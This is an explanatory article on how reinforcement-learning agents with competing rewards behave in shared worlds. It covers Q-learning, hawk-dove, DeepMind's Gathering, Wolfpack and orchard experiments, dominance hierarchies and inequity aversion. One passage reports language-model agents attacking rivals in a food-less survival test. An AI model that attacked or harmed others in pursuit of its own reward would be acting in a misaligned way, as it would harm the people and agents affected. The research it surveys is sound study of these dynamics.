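# Unscripted behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents with competing rewards in a shared world

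## How agents learn when they want the same thing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in one shared world. Each agent observes the world, acts in it and receives a number, the reward, whose total it learns to increase over time. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that sets which events add to or subtract from the reward (an apple might add one), and leaves the agent to find out how to collect reward. When apples are scarce, one agent's gain can leave less for another, and the two then have competing rewards. Researchers have watched such agents fight, exclude one another, exhaust the supply, exploit flaws in the simulated world and occasionally make peace, in settings that range from a two-player apple-gathering game in 2017 to whole towns of language models in 2026. These behaviours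 are unscripted, meaning that nobody wrote them in as instructions.

The builders of such a world want to predict what the agents will do, and to know how to change that behaviour if they don't like it. Both depend on how a single agent learns and how its learning changes when a second learner is added.

### The learning loop

A single agent learns by repeating a loop, often millions of times. It observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A run is one training or simulation from start to finish.

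The adjustment step comes in many versions. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a common one, Q-learning. The agent keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, an estimate of all the reward that will follow if it takes that action there. After every step it corrects the score a little:

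$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received and $s'$ is the new situation. The bracket holds the error, which is $r$ plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new score. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but it sometimes acts at random because otherwise it might never discover that another action works better.

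The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is the discount factor. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 90 per cent at 0.99. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor of three cells in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the last cell and each step fails one time in five. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $V$ of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. The value of the cell before it is about 0.857. Without discounting, both values would be exactly 1, because the agent always reaches the last cell eventually.

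### Several learners in one world

Lloyd Shapley defined the standard model for more than one agent in 1953. It was the first general model of a game that moves through changing situations (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Shapley called it a stochastic game, and computer scientists usually call it a Markov game. At each moment the world is in some state, and all the agents act at once. The state and their combined actions determine what each agent earns and the odds of each possible next state.

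A Markov game for $n$ agents has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$; a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ for each agent $i$; a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which is the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the agents take those actions; and a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for each agent. Agent $i$ learns to increase the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i$, its own discounted total reward. The most important details are that each agent has its own reward function, with no single score for the group, and that each reward is a function of every agent's actions.

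Many experiments use independent learners, agents that each learn from their own reward and treat the others as part of the world. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) point out in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that this approach needs no communication or central coordinator, so it scales to large systems. However, it assumes that the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that if they do, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, which ordinary methods can solve. When the others are learning too, the probabilities and rewards that the agent is estimating change while it estimates them, and its scores average over behaviour that its opponents have since changed. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges then no longer holds.

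In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) called this a feature, though an engineer would call it a defect. They wanted to find out which social effects follow from a given way of learning, and real creatures also live among other learners.

The learners might settle into an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, it is a point at which every agent's improvement loop has stopped at the same time. Mathematicians proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game has at least one equilibrium. A game may have many, though, with different rewards for different agents, and the proof does not show that learning will reach any of them.

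### Shove or yield

Two creatures, A and B, meet one piece of food. Each can shove or yield. The table gives A's reward first.

| | B yields | B shoves |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A shoves** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

This is a Markov game with a single state. Game theorists call it Chicken, and biologists call it the hawk-dove game.

Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either creature could shove and get 2 instead of 1. A fight is not one either, because each creature could back down and get 0 instead of −1. But if A shoves and B yields, neither can do better by changing only its own move. A already gets 2, the highest payoff in the table, and B would get −1 instead of 0 if it shoved. The same holds with the roles reversed, so there are two equilibria in which one creature always gives way.

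There is one more, in which the creatures act at random. Suppose B shoves with probability $p$. Yielding then earns A an average of $1-p$, and shoving earns it $2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$. The two are equal when $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and at that point A has no reason to favour either action. If both creatures shove half the time, neither gains by changing. A quarter of their meetings end in a fight, in another quarter both yield, and each creature averages 0.5, half of what steady mutual yielding would bring. *Sampling dynamics* and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021)

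 sets out the trade-off: the equilibria with a fixed loser avoid all conflict at the cost of inequality, while the symmetric one is fair and inefficient.

The rewards alone do not determine which of these will come about. The table is symmetric, so any argument that A should get the food works equally well for B. Learning readily breaks the tie. Suppose both creatures shove half the time, and then A drifts up to 55 per cent. For B, shoving now earns 0.35 and yielding 0.45, so B learns to yield more. Once B shoves only 45 per cent of the time, A earns 0.65 by shoving and 0.55 by yielding, so A shoves even more, and each adjustment widens the gap. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, a 2020 paper, reports that two naive learners, which take no account of each other's learning, end up with one always shoving and the other always yielding, and that small differences in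 their starting parameters determine which does which.

The same arithmetic shows how much an independent learner's rewards can change when its partner's behaviour changes. If the partner shoves one time in ten, shoving earns 1.7 and yielding earns 0.9. If the partner shoves nine times in ten, shoving earns −0.7 and yielding earns 0.1, so yielding becomes the better action even though the food and the reward function are unchanged.

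Sometimes the learning process predictably favours one equilibrium over the others. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with three equilibria, worth 10, 6 and 4, in which two agents always receive the same reward. A failed attempt at the best equilibrium can bring a penalty of 20. While its partner is still trying its three actions at random, an agent averages −3.33 from the action for the best equilibrium and 1.33 from the action for the worst. Two independent learners therefore settle on the equilibrium worth 4.

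### The four payoffs of a social dilemma

Researchers describe games like shove-or-yield with four payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward $R$. If both defect, each gets the punishment $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$. In shove-or-yield, yielding is cooperation and shoving is defection, so the creatures' payoffs are $T=2$, $R=1$, $S=0$ and $P=-1$.

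In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) defines this by two conditions. Each player must prefer any outcome in which the other cooperates to any in which the other defects, and each must still have a reason to defect, which can be greed ($T > R$), fear of exploitation ($P > S$), or both. Chicken involves only greed, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, involves only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both.

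Leibo and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires $2R > T + S$, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The creatures' payoffs meet the looser definition but narrowly miss the stricter one, because the two sides are equal ($2 \times 1 = 2 + 0$). Creatures able to remember their last meeting could therefore take turns with the food and do as well as if they always shared it.

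### Unscripted is not the same as unpredictable

If one number in the table changes, so that a fight brings each creature 0.5, as if they tore the food apart and lost some of it, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shoving then brings a higher reward whatever the other creature does, and mutual shoving is the only equilibrium. The naive learners in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* learn to defect, the equivalent of shoving, every time in such a game. No designer scripted this behaviour, but it is predictable from the payoff table.

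Even this prediction depends on how the agents learn. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) examines independent Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that they need not reach an equilibrium. Some settle into oscillations that appear only after millions of steps. In one case the learners settled on cooperating about 23 per cent of the time, but only after 40 million steps, so a designer who stops watching after two million may not see the eventual result. The starting scores and the discount factor both changed the outcome. Zheng and colleagues also report work in which two Q-learners came to cooperate when they kept most of their past experience and gave future reward a high weight.

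Yorulmaz and colleagues proved that, if a conjecture about how hard equilibria are to compute is true, no fast method lets independent learners get close to even a weakened form of equilibrium in every discounted Markov game. That would rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but it is a worst-case result, and many particular games are easy.

A prediction can be about the pattern, meaning the kind of outcome and how often it occurs, or about the course, meaning the exact sequence of events in one run. When two naive learners play shove-or-yield, it is easy to predict the pattern, in which one of them ends up giving way. Which learner gives way, and after how many fights, is part of the course.

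In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents. In each episode they paired the agents at random for one round of Chicken, and each agent could observe only which opponent it faced. Pecking orders formed, with one agent in each pair shoving and the other yielding. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible arrangements of who dominates whom. Only 720 of these are straight rankings, with no loops in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a separate coin toss had settled each pair, about 98 per cent of arrangements would contain a loop. The populations produced 248 different arrangements, and only 17 of those contained a loop.

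The pattern is strong, but the particular ranking that emerges looks random. Drawing 300 times at random from the 720 straight rankings would yield about 245 different ones, very close to the number the researchers counted. The pattern held for one learning algorithm at one main setting. In preliminary tests with faster learning, the agents held a rank for a while and then changed places.

Learning is hard to predict partly because training involves chance, but even without chance, the outcome can depend on where the learners start. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses two learners whose updates are fully deterministic. When they begin with opposed strategies, their starting values determine which of them changes strategy first, and that determines which equilibrium they reach. A designer who knew those values exactly could compute the result. In some games, however, the learning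 is mathematically chaotic, so even a tiny error in the starting values makes long-term predictions unreliable.

### What a designer can change

The most direct change is to the rewards. Suppose the penalty for a fight rises from 1 to 4 for each creature. In the equilibrium where both act at random, each now shoves one time in five, fights fall from 25 per cent of meetings to 4 per cent, and each creature's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. However, the harsher penalty does not remove the two equilibria in which one creature always loses, or determine which creature that is.

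A designer can also change the world so that the agents have less reason to fight, for instance by adding a second piece of food or making food grow back faster. Another option is to leave the rewards unchanged and set a rule about who moves first, which can determine who gets the food. If A moves first and B can see the move, B's best reply is to yield if A shoves and to shove if A yields. A therefore shoves and takes the food.

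Finally, behaviour depends on what the agents can perceive, how they learn and what they have already learned. When Rachum and colleagues added noise to the agents' information about whom they were facing, dominance relationships weakened, and more noise weakened them further. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* studies agents that account for how their own behaviour affects the other's learning. An agent that assumed its opponent learned faster could take advantage of one that assumed slower learning. Prior experience can matter as much. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the untrained agents' relationships with each other came to match those in the old population in a median of 80 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

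## Two agents and a patch of apples: when scarcity produces aggression

In shove-or-yield, a creature attacks by choosing to, but in a world with space and time, an agent has to find its rival, face it and strike. It must learn to do this while still learning whether attacking increases its reward. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built two small games to study this kind of conflict. They called such games sequential social dilemmas. Cooperation and defection in these games are policies carried out over many steps, and an agent can be more or less cooperative.

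### The Gathering game

Two agents move around a grid that contains a patch of apples. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. A rival that takes two hits disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting or removing a rival earns no points, so an agent benefits from firing only if it can then collect more apples.

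An agent has eight actions: it can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still. It sees the part of the grid in front of it as a small coloured image, in which it is blue and its rival is red. The two agents learn independently, each with a deep Q-network. As in ordinary Q-learning, they learn scores for actions, but a neural network computes the scores because there are far too many possible images to list in a table. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each agent learned from a store of its most recent 100,000 or so experiences. Its actions were all random at first, but the random share fell to one in ten. Training ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

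The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. They called the second setting the cost of conflict, but that describes only the victim's side, since a longer absence gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

Agents came to fire often when they trained with slow-growing apples or long absences, and less when apples were plentiful or absences were short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When learning changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

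### What an absent rival is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the agents might behave this way. Suppose the patch yields one apple every 10 steps and the agents share equally, so that each gets 0.05 apples per step. If one agent removes the other for 25 steps, it collects 2.5 apples in that time instead of 1.25, a gain of 1.25. If aiming takes five steps, during which it collects nothing, the attacker forgoes 0.25 apples, which leaves it with a net gain of one apple.

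Now suppose that the apples grow back faster, but that an agent can never collect more than one every four steps.

| Apples grown per 10 steps | Attacker's apples in 25 steps, rival present | Attacker's apples in 25 steps, rival absent | Gain | Cost of aiming | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 2.5 | 3.125 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 0.625 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
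| 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

An agent gains nothing by attacking once half the supply is as much as it can eat. Its rival then takes nothing that it could have used, and it loses the time it spends aiming. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for the peace in their richest worlds, where apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them.

The length of the rival's absence matters in the same way. In the poorest patch, removing a rival for only five steps gains the attacker 0.25, which is exactly what it loses by aiming. This may help to explain why agents fire less as training goes on in another game, CleanUp, where they must clean a river before apples will grow. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found this decline under every learning algorithm tested, with agents settling at 50 to 100 shots per episode. In CleanUp, a hit only moves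 the victim to a random starting place, and it is back in play at once, so the attacker gets very little time alone.

A designer could therefore have predicted by hand calculation that the agents would be peaceful when apples were plentiful and would fight when an attack removed a rival for a long time. The calculation is less accurate about how much they would fight. In the table, an attack is worth most when the apple supply is moderate, but the trained agents fired more as apples became scarcer. The table leaves out idle time. An agent waiting for apples to grow back gives up nothing by going after its rival, so aiming in a poor patch probably sacrifices fewer apples than assumed in the table.

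Apples can also become scarce because more agents want them. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) is a survival game with much richer rules. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues rewarded each agent individually and found that agents collected food, drink and stone less often as the population grew. They attributed the decline partly to competition, though they did not measure whether the agents attacked one another.

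### Shots and hits

Aggression in Gathering means the beam-use rate, which is the number of times the agents fire divided by the number of steps in which both are in play. The denominator leaves out steps with only one agent in play, because that agent has nobody to hit. But the rate includes shots that miss or have no target.

Some of the firing is also accidental. When a tenth of an agent's actions are random and one in eight of those fires the beam, an agent that never chooses to fire will still do so about 12 times in 1,000 steps. An agent with no apples in reach loses nothing by firing at empty ground, so scarcity could raise the number of shots without changing how much harm the agents do.

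Another experiment shows that a raw count of attacks can make peaceful agents look violent. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents in one version of a survival game learned to avoid hurting their opponent. They used the attack action constantly when nobody was in range and almost stopped when an opponent came close.

The main finding of the Gathering experiment probably holds despite this objection, because the researchers also measured how the policies affected each other's apples. Agents from the worlds with the most firing did take apples from peaceful rivals. Small differences in the beam-use rate are harder to interpret.

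### A payoff table built from trained agents

To find out whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues had to reduce it to the four payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. These depend on what the agents have learned to do, so the researchers could not work them out from the rules alone. They estimated them by experiment and obtained what is called an empirical payoff matrix.

They first took trained policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short absences as cooperators, and trained policies from worlds with scarce apples and long absences as defectors. More generally, their definition sets two thresholds on a measure such as the beam-use rate. A policy below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, one above the upper threshold as defecting, and one in between as neither.

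They then drew two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each from the two sets of policies and had them play an episode together. They repeated this until the average rewards stopped changing. The average reward was $R$ for each of two cooperators and $P$ for each of two defectors. In a mixed pair, it was $T$ for the defector and $S$ for the cooperator. They did this separately for each combination of apple growth and absence, so each version of the world had its own table.

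Some versions were not dilemmas. Most of the rest had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear favour defection. Greed favoured aggression because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take all the apples. Fear favoured it because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one did worse than if it had fought back. Two aggressive agents usually took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the patch, but a peaceful agent never had that time against an aggressive one. Shove-or-yield is a game of Chicken instead, because a fight is the worst outcome for both creatures.

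The exact payoffs warrant caution because the tables pair policies that did not necessarily learn together, and independent learners can overfit to the partner they trained with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this effect by training pairs of agents several times under identical conditions, then swapping partners between runs. In a laser-tag game, where tagging an opponent earns a point, the swap reduced the agents' reward by 34 per cent on one small map and 72 per cent on another. In an apple-gathering game without tagging, it reduced their reward by 0.3 per cent. By analogy, the payoff for two peaceful agents in Gathering is probably reliable, and the three that involve an aggressive agent are less so.

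Researchers still use the basic method. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applied it to two new environments, using agents run by a language model, GPT-6-Luna. Cooperators were instructed to care about the whole group, and defectors to care only about their own score. Both environments passed the test for a sequential social dilemma. Using instructions avoids having to train cooperators and defectors in separate worlds, but it makes the labels depend on how the model interprets a few sentences.

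The four payoffs show what kind of dilemma a game contains. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how severe the dilemma is by finding the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while exchanging the rest still resolves it. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with $T=4$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. If each player gives a quarter of its reward to the other, a defector facing a cooperator ends up with 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. A cooperator facing a defector ends up with 1, the same as it would get by defecting. Each player can therefore keep at most 75 per cent of its reward. A lower maximum would mean a more severe dilemma.

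### Patience, memory and experience

The researchers next kept the environment the same and varied the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is probably because tagging a rival brings only a delayed reward.

By the earlier arithmetic, an attack in the poorest patch nets one apple if later apples count in full. That falls to 0.81 apples at a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the experiment, and to 0.07 at 0.9. Below about 0.87, the attack is a loss. The value falls because the five steps of aiming come before the extra apples. In the richest worlds, even patient agents did not learn to attack, since there was no later gain to wait for.

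Elsewhere, patience has the opposite effect. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), a simulation of many learners on a lattice, lowering the discount factor reduced cooperation, which became negligible at 0.7 and below. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions under which learners keep cooperating. One of their cases is a repeated game in which helping costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, and both players can see what each did in the previous round. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if the two players did the same thing last time and defects if they did not. It is stable when

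$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

If a player loses 1 by helping and the other player gains 3, the discount factor must be above one half for cooperation to last. A player that values the future less than this defects to avoid the immediate loss.

These results are compatible with those from Gathering. A patient agent favours actions that bring reward later, and which actions do so depends on how the other agents can respond. In the game that Geng and colleagues analysed, a defector loses the other player's help in the next round. Leibo told a reporter, in New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017), that the agents in Gathering had no short-term memory and so could not infer the other agent's intentions. They could not respond as the players in Geng's game did, because without memory they could not base their next move on an attack they no longer saw.

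Geng and colleagues show that agents can also sustain cooperation without remembering each other if selfish behaviour visibly damages the world and so lowers later rewards. The apples in Gathering grow back on the same schedule however greedily the agents collect them, but in the orchard game of the next section, greedy collection affects regrowth.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, found that giving learners memory and a chance to respond can change how they behave. Their agent learns two policies, one that helps its partner and one that works against it, and switches between them depending on how the partner acts. It never sees the partner's reward, so it estimates how good an outcome is for the partner by applying its own scores with the roles reversed. In two-player dilemmas, a single agent of this kind led ordinary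 learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. A designer who controls only one of the two agents may therefore be able to influence the other.

Agents also defected less when Leibo and colleagues let each one learn from a store of a million experiences instead of 100,000. For Gathering, they suggest that a larger store contains more examples of the rival's behaviour, which are more useful for learning to dodge than for learning to aim, and that attacking becomes less rewarding as agents get better at dodging.

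### Network size and the Wolfpack game

The result that attracted the most attention was that agents with larger neural networks fired more often in Gathering than agents with smaller ones. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, their own summary for a general audience, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) added that this was true however scarce or plentiful the apples were.

The second game, Wolfpack, gave the opposite result. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey around a grid. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one. The wolves made more joint captures when the researchers raised either the bonus for a joint capture or the distance within which a wolf counted as present.

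The wolves learned two ways to cooperate that no one had programmed. Some pairs met first and then hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other wolf before making the capture.

In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and hit a moving target. Hunting alone is fairly simple, while hunting together requires a wolf to adjust to its partner's position. A larger network can represent more complicated behaviour, so it helps with the harder option, which is attack in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

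Depending on the settings, Wolfpack produced examples of Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so some versions of the two games had the same kind of payoff table. A theorist could not have predicted from those tables alone that agents would behave differently in the two games. The tables omit how hard each policy is to learn, which determined the effect of network size.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared two network sizes in two games, and the games differ in many ways besides the difficulty of cooperating. A better test would change only the difficulty. For instance, if a much wider beam made aiming easy, the gap between large and small networks in Gathering should shrink.

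### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

Some press coverage turned the network-size result into a general rule. SiliconANGLE (2017) wrote that a smarter AI is more likely to be aggressive than cooperative. Quartz's *Google's AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* reported that more intelligent networks were quicker to become aggressive where aggression was rewarded, and asked about the link between intelligence and aggression. Both articles also described the Wolfpack result, which contradicts the rule. The evidence supports Inverse's conclusion that one cannot predict from an agent's intelligence alone whether it will attack.

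"Smarter" also overstates what the researchers changed, which was the number of units in a very small network. A larger store of experience could equally be said to make an agent more capable, but it made the agents less aggressive. Quartz's figure of 40 million rounds was also about a thousand times too high, because the 40 million were single steps.

Later experiments have not revealed a simple rule either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put pairs of language-model agents in a world with no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in none. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse as a group depends on how much of the resource there is per agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025)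 warns that conflicts between agents with different goals may get worse as AI systems become more capable, but says these systems could also help settle conflicts by mediating or finding compromises that people had missed.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) comes closest to rerunning Gathering with far more capable players. Gallego asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to each write a program for playing the game. Ten agents all ran the same program on a large map, where two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. The model then revised its program three times using the results. In one condition, it received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of how equally the agents shared the apples, how long the supply lasted and how many agents remained in play.

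With the fuller feedback, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories, so each agent collected the apples nearest to it and none fired. With the reward alone, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The best peaceful program collected 4.59 apples per step across the group, compared with 0.77 for a simple Q-learner. But the extra feedback made little difference to the harvest, since Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step without it.

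Capable players can thus find a peaceful way to play Gathering that the 2017 agents had no obvious means of finding. But Gallego's agents shared one program, and the models that wrote it were instructed to raise the agents' average reward rather than any single agent's, so tagging another agent mostly removed a collector. The models still wrote combat routines when they were given only the reward, so an attack in a game like this does not always show that attacking increases reward.

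## Twelve agents and a shared orchard: collapse, exclusion and changed rewards

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve agents in a shared orchard. Unlike in Gathering, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy their own supply. The apples are what economists call a common-pool resource, like fisheries and groundwater. It is hard to keep others from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. The standard prediction is that selfish users will take more than the resource can replace until little or nothing is left, an outcome called the tragedy of the commons.

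The agents were independent learners with small deep Q-networks, like those in Gathering, and earned reward only by collecting apples. A single hit from an agent's beam removed a rival for 25 steps. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, after which the orchard returned to its original state.

### How a patch dies

The chance that an empty apple site grows a new apple at each step depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The chance is zero if there are none, 1 per cent if there are one or two, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 10 per cent if there are more.

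A small patch might have five sites arranged like a plus sign, far from any other apples. Every site lies within two squares of the other four, so every remaining apple helps each empty site regrow.

| Apples standing | Empty sites | Chance that each regrows, per step | New apples per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
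| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0 |

A lone agent does best here if it always leaves three apples unpicked. It then collects about 100 apples in 1,000 steps, whereas an agent that immediately picks every apple in the patch gets five.

Now suppose the patch has three apples and an agent takes one. The patch needs about 34 steps, on average, to replace it, and would otherwise have produced 3.4 apples in that time. A lone agent would be giving up 3.4 apples to get one. If twelve agents share the harvest equally, however, the agent that takes the apple keeps all of it and bears only a twelfth of the loss, about 0.3 apples. With these numbers, an agent gains from taking the extra apple when four or more agents share the patch.

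When twelve agents share the orchard, each also has a reason to eat the last apple in a patch. At the experiment's default discount factor of 0.99, a patch with one apple left is worth about 5.9 apples to a lone agent that lets it recover, but only about half an apple to each of twelve agents. That is less than the one apple an agent could eat now. An agent that holds back also cannot be sure that the next one will.

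This arithmetic implies that one agent will preserve an orchard and that twelve will ruin it. Perolat and colleagues confirmed the single-agent case by training an agent alone on a small map, where it learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy.

### From plenty to collapse to conflict

An agent's own reward reveals little about the state of the orchard, so the researchers tracked four measures of the whole group. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is about 500 if the harvest is steady through a 1,000-step episode and much lower if the apples run out early. Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody tags anyone, and every 40 hits in an episode lower it by one, because each hit removes an agent for 25 of the 1,000 steps. Equality is

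$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward in the episode and $N$ is the number of agents. It equals 1 if all agents earn the same and falls to $1/12$ if one of the twelve takes everything.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents were too unskilled to do much damage. At first they wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across. This left plenty uneaten, and the total harvest was already near its peak. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped, so peace rose.

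The agents then became so good at picking apples, the only thing that earned them reward, that they stripped the orchard by the middle of each episode and nothing more could grow. At the low point, around episode 1,500, the group was collecting less than half as many apples as when the agents had moved at random.

The recovery came from agents tagging one another. When apples were very scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and they later did so when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. With more agents out of play, fewer were picking, so the orchard had time to regrow. Keeping an average of eight agents in play, for example, would take 160 hits per episode.

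A control experiment supports this explanation. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, sustainability ended up considerably lower and the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode was over, so learned restraint alone was not enough to preserve the orchard.

Economic theory predicts the collapse. The recovery is easy to explain afterwards, since removing pickers protects the apples, but the researchers had not built it into the model. Only a simulation could show when each phase would begin.

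The agents also fought more than was good for them as a group. The researchers measured this with a Schelling diagram, which extends the payoff table to many players by plotting what an agent earns from each of two policies as the number of other agents following each policy changes. After 3,000 episodes, an agent with a tagging policy earned more than one without, however many of the others tagged. The only equilibrium was therefore for everyone to tag, but the group's total reward was highest when seven agents did not tag.

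### Territory and walls

Perolat and colleagues next allowed only one of the twelve agents to tag. It took over a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested sustainably inside its territory. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining land, and each collected fewer apples than the tagger. By the patch arithmetic, an agent with no competitors bears the whole loss from overpicking and so has a reason to avoid it. People who share a resource sometimes also protect it by excluding others, and fisheries are the best-known case.

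The researchers built maps with walled regions to find out what happens when every agent can exclude others. Three maps had the same apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. The first had a single entrance to each region, the second had two more entrances to each, and the third had no interior walls. Another map had single entrances, but its apples were packed more densely in one corner, where they grew back faster.

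Rewards became more unequal the easier a region was to guard. On the two maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to keep others out took a large share of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region was richer. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage.

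A designer can therefore change the pattern by moving walls, without changing the rewards or the learning algorithm. Which agent ends up rich depends on which one happens to learn first, so it can vary between runs. The designer must also decide whether to allow exclusion, because the territories in the lone-tagger experiment protected apples for their owner's benefit.

### Making inequality costly

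Another option is to change what the agents receive reward for. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a distaste for unequal outcomes. They took the idea from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down money to avoid an unfair result. Each agent learns from an adjusted reward:

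$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary reward and $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s recent rewards. At every step, the update $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$ shrinks the total by a fixed factor and adds the new reward, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Without this smoothing, an agent would look rich only on the steps when it ate an apple.

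The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead, and they compare it to guilt. Their strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ for envy and $\beta = 0.05$ for guilt. With these values, if two agents have running totals of 3 and 1, the agent with 1 is penalised $5 \times 2 = 10$ points per step, and the agent with 3 is penalised only $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$.

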